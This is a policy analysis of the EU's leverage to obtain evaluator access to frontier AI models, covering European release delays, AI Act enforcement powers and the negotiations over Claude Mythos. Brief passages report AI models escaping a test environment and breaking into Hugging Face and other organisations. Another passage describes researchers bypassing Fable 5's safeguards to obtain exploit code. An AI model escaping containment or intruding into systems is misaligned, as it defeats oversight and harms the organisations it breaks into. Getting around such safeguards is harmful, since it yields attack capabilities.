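Skilled workers matter too. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American developers recruit there and in Zurich, Paris and Singapore. A government can't easily use this as a threat, because driving out a research office would lose it jobs, tax revenue and often the engineers, many of whom the company can offer posts elsewhere. Talent probably helps a country more by supplying its evaluator with staff whom developers respect.

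### Late and missing releases in Europe

Developers have repeatedly had to choose between complying with European rules, launching late and not launching in Europe at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, with the United States as the baseline.

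These shares correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in Britain, close to the total of 68 cases whose causes the researchers assessed. They tentatively attributed 56 of these mainly to regulation. In nine others, the main cause appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. If regulation had caused no delays, the 12 cases not attributed mainly to it would have made up less than 2 percent of the 750 possible launches (375 releases in each of two markets).

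Market size alone does not decide who gets models first. The EU did worse than Britain, though its economy is more than five times as large. Data protection law appears to have been the main obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. The EU and Britain have similar laws, but GovAI's researchers think the difference probably comes from the EU's more aggressive enforcement and from how long its regulators took to explain how the rules apply to language models. Models that handle images, audio or live video ran into more trouble than text models.

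Market size may still explain why the EU got the other 89 percent on time. Companies had to pay lawyers and adapt products to launch there, and they would have had less reason to do this for a poorer market with the same rules. The report compares only two rich markets, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right. Delays became rarer over the period, possibly because the companies had turned from research organisations into businesses that wanted to sell as widely as possible, or because regulators had clarified the rules. Market size matters much only in the first of these explanations.

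The researchers judged the most likely cause of each delay from public sources. This method works well when a regulator has published an order and the company launches soon after meeting it. It is less reliable when the main evidence is the company's own explanation. A developer that wants weaker rules has a reason to blame them for a delay, and one that is short of computing capacity may prefer not to tell its investors. Most delays have several causes, so the researchers had to judge which one mattered most to label it "primary". The count also misses changes that a company made to a product worldwide to satisfy Europe, because those cause no delay relative to the United States.

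Counting releases equally gives a minor update the same weight as a major launch, so GovAI's researchers used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by general ability, to see how often Europeans lacked the best model. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model, while EU users waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic did not offer Claude 3 Opus in its web app in the EU. Developers there could use the model through the API from the first day.

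That delay probably cost Anthropic very little. The EU accounted for an estimated $41 million of its 2024 revenue, or about $8 million over 71 days. Subscriptions brought in less than 20 percent of revenue in 2025. If the same was true in 2024, the missing web app cost the company less than $2 million, a loss a company can easily accept to give its lawyers another two months. Anthropic kept selling to European businesses throughout, so the case is only weak evidence of what it would do if it had to give up those sales.

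In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or Britain. But by then developers had begun to keep some of their most capable models off the open market everywhere. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as models released only to selected organisations. Such models don't count as delayed in Europe because they aren't publicly available in the United States either, so evaluators can still have poor access to the models they most want to test even when no public release is late.

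### Meta's European releases

Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU and 15 percent in Britain, the highest overall rate of the four companies. Europe was still a large market for Meta, supplying about 23 percent of its revenue in 2024.

In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta's privacy practices for the whole EU, asked the company to postpone training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta paused the training in the EU and Britain and delayed launching its AI assistant there, arguing that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. After talks with the British regulator, it launched the assistant in Britain in October. EU users got a text-only version in March 2025.

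Meta also used licences to withhold models. When it released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, it let people and companies based in the EU use the small text models but not the larger ones that could interpret images. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation, and it imposed the same kind of restriction on Llama 4 the following April. Consumers could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with the models, so the restriction mainly affected European developers and researchers.

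Meta gave these models away, so it lost almost no revenue by withholding them, and it went on selling advertising in Europe. The EU's leverage in this dispute therefore depended on how much of Meta's European revenue was tied to this particular release, not on the total. The European firms that could not use the models also had a reason to take Meta's side. In September 2024, Meta and dozens of companies and researchers, including Spotify and Ericsson, published an open letter asking the EU for clearer and more consistent rules on AI training data.

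### Earlier launches in smaller markets

GovAI's researchers did not examine Africa or Southeast Asia, but individual launches show that small markets do not always get products last. In April 2024 Meta extended its AI assistant to Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa, Uganda, Zambia, Zimbabwe and Singapore, among other countries. Malawi, whose annual output is little more than $10 billion, got it eleven months before Germany. The first version worked only in English, which helps explain the choice of countries, but English-speaking Britain did not get it until October.

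Anthropic followed a similar order. In October 2023 it opened its web app to 95 countries, including several in Africa and Southeast Asia but none in the EU. Customers in those countries could use Claude 3 Opus in the app while customers in the EU waited. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, in India in August 2025 and in Indonesia a month later, before offering it in the United States.

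These examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers serve markets in order of size. They do not give a rate like the 11 percent for the EU, however, and other products may have reached the same countries late because of languages or payment systems. Opening a web app in one more country costs little if the company changes nothing for that country. Meta earned hardly any revenue in Malawi, but the government there had not asked it to stop using users' posts, and Meta could choose the price, languages, features and release date.

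A quick launch of this kind gives an evaluator only ordinary paid access. It also gives the government a product it could ban to back up a later demand, though the developer may then find it cheaper to leave the market than to comply.

### Meta's removal of news in Canada

In 2023, Meta carried out a threat to remove news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers for it. Parliament passed the Online News Act that June to make large platforms pay, and Meta began blocking news links and publishers' pages for Canadian users on 1 August. The block was still in place two years later.

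Meta could have afforded to pay. Draft regulations set the contribution at 4 percent of a platform's estimated Canadian revenue, and officials put Meta's bill at about C$62 million a year. Those figures imply that the calculation covered about C$1.6 billion in revenue. If Canada had threatened to ban Facebook altogether, a 4 percent chance of losing that revenue would have meant an expected loss equal to the bill. But the act applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta avoided the payment by removing news and kept its Canadian users and advertisers.

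The government's main response was to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram, where it had been spending about C$10 million a year, less than 1 percent of the revenue in question. Meta said that news links made up less than 3 percent of what people worldwide saw in their Facebook feeds, and data from the analytics company Similarweb showed almost no change in Canadians' use of Facebook in the first month. Publishers suffered much more. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in *Old News, New Reality* (2024) that Canadian news outlets had lost 85 percent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram after a year.

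Google faced the same Canadian act and also threatened to remove news links, but it settled. People use a search engine partly to find news, so a gap in the results could send them to a competitor. In November 2023, Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year, after officials had estimated its contribution at C$172 million. Its threat reduced the payment by about 40 percent, even though it had more to lose by removing news than the company that left. The size of the Canadian market cannot explain why one company left and the other paid.

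Two years earlier, Australia had obtained more from Meta than Canada did, despite having a smaller economy. Meta blocked news in Australia in February 2021, lifted the block after about a week when the government agreed to amend its law, and then signed deals with publishers. In 2024 it announced that it would not renew them. By the time of the Canadian dispute, Australia's law had become a model for Canada's, so Meta had reason to consider future bills from other governments as well as the C$62 million.

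An AI developer facing a demand for access shares this worry about precedent. If the law allows, it can also do what Meta did when it withheld news but kept Facebook available, and remove only the product that triggers the duty. For example, if a government requires outside testing of any model above a certain level of ability, the developer can keep selling its older models there and withhold the newest. Even the EU has much less leverage against this partial withdrawal, as the earlier calculation showed.

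But a leading model is worth more to its developer than news was to Meta. Facebook's users stayed for their friends and groups, whereas a business that buys AI wants the model itself. Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models appear. A developer that withholds its newest model from a market could therefore lose customers to a rival that accepts testing. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, according to Almazora, so they can switch more easily. The comparison with Canada is strongest when one developer has a clear lead, or when all of them refuse together, because customers then have no better alternative.

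The Canadian demand also differs from a demand for testing because Meta would have received little in return for its payments, which is why it treated them as a tax. Developers often benefit from outside testing, so they would be less likely to leave a market over it than over a demand that brought them nothing, such as a long delay or a copy of the weights on a foreign server.

### Small markets that make demands

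Italy's economy is about the size of Canada's, and it won concessions from OpenAI within a month. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI had to meet the regulator's conditions to offer ChatGPT in Italy at all, and it could do so with little effort. It also had reason to expect similar questions from other European regulators, which the same changes would help address.

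How readily a developer enters or leaves a small market thus depends on what the government there asks for. If it asks for nothing, any profit is enough, and the developer may launch early. Once the government enforces a demand, the developer stays only if its profit in that market covers the cost of meeting it, leaving aside precedent and reputation. A profit of $100 million easily covers a privacy notice or a set of tests on a finished model, but not a month's delay to a worldwide launch. When Meta threatened to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Nigeria over fines and regulatory demands, the cost of those fines and demands relative to its Nigerian business mattered more than the number of Nigerians who used the apps.

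## The EU AI Act's power to demand access, and the Brussels effect

The EU wrote its demand for model access into law in the 2024 AI Act. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can add other models because of their abilities or number of users, according to its question-and-answer page.

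### From a request for documents to a ban

| Article | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Developers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | At all times, for models with systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission may request documents and information | When it needs them to check compliance, or when its scientific panel makes a well-founded request |
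| 92 | The Commission may evaluate a model and demand access to it | When the answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | The Commission may request corrective measures, up to withdrawal from the market | When "necessary and appropriate", with an extra condition for measures that reduce a risk |
| 101 | The Commission may fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the developer breaks the rules or refuses a request, intentionally or through negligence |

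The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* only imposes duties on developers, although news reports sometimes credit it with the power to examine models. A developer can meet all of these duties with its own staff and outside testers of its choice. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, the Commission can request documents, but it needs Article 92 to get access to the model.

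Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission two grounds for evaluating a model. The Commission can check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if it has already requested information and found it insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, and in that case it can demand access without requesting information first. Such an investigation typically follows a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, but the Commission does not have to wait for one. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but does not need the Board's approval. A developer therefore cannot block a demand by persuading a few governments to oppose it, as it could if the member states had to agree again on a joint threat each time.

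Article 92 mentions access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the European Commission may ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for permission to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It may ask for everything the developer's own employees can use. This gives the EU a legal claim to more access than developers had been giving outside evaluators voluntarily.

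The regulation also lets the Commission set a minimum connection speed, which matters for tests that need hundreds of long runs, and make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. But logs also help a developer notice stolen credentials, so it is likely to resist this demand more than most others.

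The main weakness of this power is timing. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 does not mention evaluation before release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. Under the Act, a developer can launch a model without first giving the Commission access or waiting for an evaluation, and the model stays on the market until the Commission acts against it.

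Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and the article sets no such condition for these measures. In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of an infringement. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

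### What a fine would cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* text lists refusing access to a model as a separate reason for a fine. A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. If the "preceding financial year" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, a fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue and could exceed $1 billion. Exclusion from the EU would cost Anthropic more, about $3.6 billion in profit over a year at October's rate of sales and a 42 percent margin.

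The threat of a fine is more credible than that of a ban, however, because European users keep the product. In the earlier example, a four-week delay to a worldwide launch costs a developer 0.38 percent of a year's revenue, or about 0.16 percent after computing costs. If revenue is steady, a maximum fine outweighs the delay once the developer puts the chance of being fined at about 5 percent, compared with 4 percent for a full ban. But if revenue grows tenfold in a year, roughly as Anthropic's did in 2024 and 2025, a fine based on last year's turnover is small relative to current revenue, and the threshold rises above 50 percent. Fines therefore work best against slower-growing companies, such as Google.

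### The Code of Practice

Most leading developers rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first signatories that August included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so.

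The code does more for outside evaluators than Article 55 does. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless it is similar to a model they have already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. After release, they are supposed to give some evaluators free access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. But the developer picks the evaluators, so a signatory could comply by using an American non-profit and never give a European public body access.

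The Commission can influence this choice through its definition of "qualified". It has held a workshop on the subject and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A definition that only a few American and British teams can meet would leave European evaluators no better off.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that would use them had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may describe the same staff. If they don't, the team is about twice as large.

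The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, how much access developers give to outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers got no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission.

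The question about evaluators may turn out to be the most useful for access, because access contracts are mostly secret but Article 91 lets the Commission ask every developer in its market about them.

The later requests concerned two incidents from July. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three organisations. In September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the AI Office sent both companies the requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

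By late November, the Commission had gone on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to a summary of press reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission had not announced any use of Article 92 by 6 December. It was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds the replies insufficient, it will have met the condition for a compliance evaluation and could demand access to the models.

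Four months is not long for a regulator, and the Commission may have good reason to collect documents before it tests anything. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within weeks of the first requests. If each step takes several months, the Commission will usually be testing a model that its developer has already replaced.

### Models that no one in the EU can buy

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the July incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The models were in testing when they escaped. According to an OpenAI report quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), a research model that OpenAI used only internally played the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face break-in.

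*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), interprets the Act narrowly, as covering models only once they are placed on the EU market and not during earlier research, development or prototyping. On this reading, a developer that never offers a model in the EU has no duties under the Act for that model.

Andrš argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. One argument rests on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which counts a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists three conditions for exempting internal use: the use is not essential to a product or service for others, it does not affect people's rights, and the model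 does not have systemic risk. A frontier model fails the last condition, so its developer cannot use the exemption.

However, the developer needs the exception only if it has put a system into service. For a company's own use, the Act defines "putting into service" as use in the EU. Having engineers in Dublin or Paris write code with an unreleased model might meet that definition, but having only staff in California use it might not. Courts also use a preamble to interpret a law, but it adds no duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* supports a fairly broad reading, under which the rules can cover models used for internal work that is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

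The Commission has a stronger case when a model later goes on sale, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. One of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. The Commission could ask how OpenAI assessed the risks of testing Sol, whatever a court decides about the research model.

The dispute matters to evaluators because, if the narrow reading is right, a developer can avoid Article 92 by keeping its strongest model in-house or offering it only to selected American organisations. The developer would also have a reason to leave European organisations out of a trusted-access programme, since supplying even one of them free of charge could bring the model under the Act.

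### Does access spread like a product standard?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term *Brussels effect* in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The effect is *de facto* when companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. It is *de jure* when other governments pass similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want local competitors to bear the same costs and lobby for them. Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto effect: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, strict rules, targets that cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere, and production or conduct that a company cannot easily divide between markets.

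Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), when the Act was still a draft. They forecast that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the law, with the de facto form most likely for large American technology companies whose systems the Act would class as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. They paid close attention to how early in development a company would have to split its product into European and non-European versions, since an early split costs more.

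The EU's market is large enough for the Brussels effect, accounting for an estimated 10.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Its access rules are also strict, at least on paper. Its regulatory capacity is more doubtful, because the Commission has the legal powers but has not yet shown that it can run a demanding evaluation of a closed frontier model against the developer's wishes.

Bradford's condition that the targets of regulation cannot easily move away holds only in part. Rules on consumer products are hard to escape because the consumers stay where they are, whereas a bank can move its trading to another country. European users of AI also stay where they are, so a developer cannot escape the rules by moving its headquarters. But the weights and the engineers who would give an evaluator access to them are mostly in the United States, where the government can forbid the transfer. A developer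 can also withhold a single model from Europe, as Meta did, and keep the rest of its business there.

The hardest condition of the Brussels effect for access to meet is non-divisibility, which means that a company can't easily treat the EU differently from other markets. A manufacturer that removes a chemical from a toy for Europe has to redesign the toy, and may find it cheaper to sell the new version everywhere. A developer can give the AI Office a login without changing its product, so it can refuse access to everyone else at almost no extra cost. A confidentiality clause can also keep other governments from learning what the EU received.

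Giving the EU access could still make it easier for a developer to give others access, because it can reuse the interface and redacted documents it has already prepared. But the developer can foresee this, and may resist the EU's demands more strongly as a result.

### What does spread

Changes to a model are more likely to spread beyond the EU than access to the model. If an evaluation in Brussels leads a developer to retrain a model so that it no longer helps with a certain kind of attack, keeping the old version for other markets would mean maintaining two models. Filters are easier to limit to one region, because a company can switch a classifier on for European users only. Whether other countries benefit from an EU finding would therefore depend on how the developer fixes the problem.

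Once a developer publishes a safety report for Europe, evaluators anywhere can read it, including those in Nairobi or Jakarta. It is harder to say how much of this publishing is due to the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU had finished the Act, and the code partly formalized what such companies already did. California also passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish frameworks and reports on new models. The EU did not start the practice, but it may have made companies slower to abandon it.

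Article 55 applies confidentiality rules to trade secrets and other information that the AI Office obtains, so the Office cannot simply forward the most useful documents, such as a developer's internal risk assessment, to a partner abroad.

Other governments may find it easier to adopt the EU's evaluation methods than to obtain the information it collects. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold an online workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators work with a developer's models, staff and documents for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks what such evaluators should see, how long they should stay and when a company may withhold their findings. Other governments could use the answers as a template for contracts with developers, although a developer would still have to agree to sign.

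### Copying Article 92 without the EU's market

Any parliament can pass a law with the wording of Article 92, but whether a developer obeys it depends partly on the penalty. On the earlier estimates of market shares and margins, a fine of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would equal about eight months of Anthropic's profits in the EU, more than three years of its profits in ASEAN, nearly five years in the African Union and about 24 years in Singapore. A developer facing such a fine outside the EU might prefer to leave the market, which limits what a smaller state can credibly threaten.

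A smaller fine may be enough if the state asks for something that costs the developer little. If access costs Anthropic $5 million, a credible fine of $20 million should persuade it to comply, and its estimated profit in Singapore is large enough that it would have no reason to leave. A state of that size could demand tests on a finished model, or copies of documents the developer has already prepared for the EU.

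South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's law in several ways, including special duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing. Korean officials can investigate companies, but the law as passed caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's maximum. That is too small to make a frontier developer comply. A developer may still comply because it wants good relations with a government that is also a large customer, or because the duties require little extra work once it has met the EU's.

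Governments are also trying to spread testing by agreement. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Such an agreement would not depend on whether a developer can give access in one market and withhold it in another, because all the signatories would demand it. The agreement would need the United States to join, or at least not object.

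### Will the EU use its powers?

Sceptics point first to the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Brussels effect most likely for these systems, so their forecast will take longer to test. A legislature that delays one part of a law under pressure from industry may also weaken another, but so far Articles 91 to 93 and 101 are unchanged in the Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks the Omnibus's amendments.

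Pressure from Washington may be a greater obstacle. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff would add roughly €5 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic's estimated EU sales in the first nine months of 2026. American importers would bear part of the tariff, but developers know that the threat still makes it more expensive for the EU to punish them.

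The EU has held firm on some digital rules. McNeil reports that it imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before its AI powers began, although earlier fines had annoyed Trump. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has promised to keep enforcing the Act and seeking an international agreement. EU leaders renewed that effort after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. But a fine for anticompetitive conduct is a poor guide to what would happen if the EU demanded the weights of a model that Washington treats as a strategic asset. A developer facing both an EU order and a US export ban would probably obey its home government, and could argue that its refusal was neither intentional nor negligent.

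Uuk reports that critics in Europe also complain that enforcement is slow and under-resourced. The Commission can appoint independent experts to make up for its small staff, and has hired a lead scientific adviser for testing. But the implementing regulation requires it to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the most experienced evaluators have worked under such contracts, because that was how they got access to models. The rule gives developers grounds to object to these evaluators, though it doesn't bar them outright. If the Commission applied it strictly, it would have few experts to choose from.

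In November, three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build enough expertise to check developers' declarations about their own models. The bargaining argument supports them on one point, since a developer that has received only questionnaires will consider a ban unlikely. Starting with a routine evaluation would make a ban seem more likely without any loss to users.

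According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A team on the premises could see a model before launch and would not need a new demand for each release. The Commission's existing powers may not allow this. They cover access to a model, its code and its computers, but not placing staff in a San Francisco office, which would need the company's consent and probably the US government's tolerance. Anthropic has committed to accepting embedded evaluators from outside the company, but a company that does this voluntarily can choose which evaluators to accept.

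Martino Lena objects that access alone will not let the AI Office judge a model, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when a test is conclusive. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities, for example, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another developer could count refusals as failures and make its model look much safer. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of such choices, where each developer would have to state and explain its own. The Office could also make some of these choices itself if it used Article 92 to obtain a version of the model that does not refuse.

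## The EU's five-month wait for Claude Mythos

The EU negotiated its first access to a Claude Mythos model without an order under the AI Act. The talks lasted from April to September 2026. For 18 days during the talks, the US government prohibited Anthropic from letting any foreigner use its newest models.

### From the first release to an offer

In early April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before attackers had a similarly capable model. By June, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). European banks and public bodies run much of the same software, but no EU institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic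 is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

Anthropic wanted to expand the programme within weeks. At the end of April the White House told the company that it opposed adding about 70 organisations, citing computing capacity and security, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government. These discussions took place before any export order existed.

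Anthropic declined to attend a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, saying the invitation had come at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the members (MEPs) at the hearing that her talks with the company had not produced access. She also said that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction on 2 August, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Also in May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, asking her to seek access for ENISA, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

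OpenAI then offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's work with governments, made the offer in a letter, and the Commission publicly welcomed it on 11 May. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the offer covered the AI Office, European governments and businesses, and included briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said officials had also held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic, but that the two sets of talks were "at different stages".

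Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson said. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

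On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Each organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model. ENISA's invitation came during this general expansion, so it is harder to read as a concession to the EU alone.

### What the US order barred

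Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, while only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it. The order took effect immediately and applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

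The order applied based on nationality rather than location, so ENISA's staff could not have avoided it by testing the model in San Francisco. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

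Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the order appears not to have applied to Mythos Preview, the newest Mythos model when Anthropic made its offer to ENISA. Anthropic did not say in its June statements whether ENISA could have used Mythos Preview in the meantime. If it could have, the order alone does not explain the delay in June.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then repeated the work with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, the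 order kept foreigners from an ability they could already get elsewhere.

The Amazon report was about Fable 5, whose safeguards are supposed to stop such requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic relies on choosing its users carefully. A better filter could therefore make Fable 5 acceptable to the US government without settling which foreign organisations should have access to Mythos 5.

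### How Washington lifted it

Allies got no exemption, and when Britain asked for one it was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The Commission discussed Europe's access to Anthropic's most advanced models with the White House, but the article describes no specific European offer or threat. It also lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access in June, which conflicts with the Commission's later statement that the agency did not yet have access.

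ENISA went ahead with a meeting at Anthropic's San Francisco offices on 18 June. A Commission spokesperson said the two sides had arranged it before the Commerce Department's order (Landauro, 2026, *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says*). The talks concerned secure access, but by then Anthropic also had to find an arrangement that would not breach the order, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*.

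On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreigners working for Anthropic or an approved organisation could also use the model again, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. Access now depended on the nationality of the organisation, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American power company but not at ENISA.

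The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

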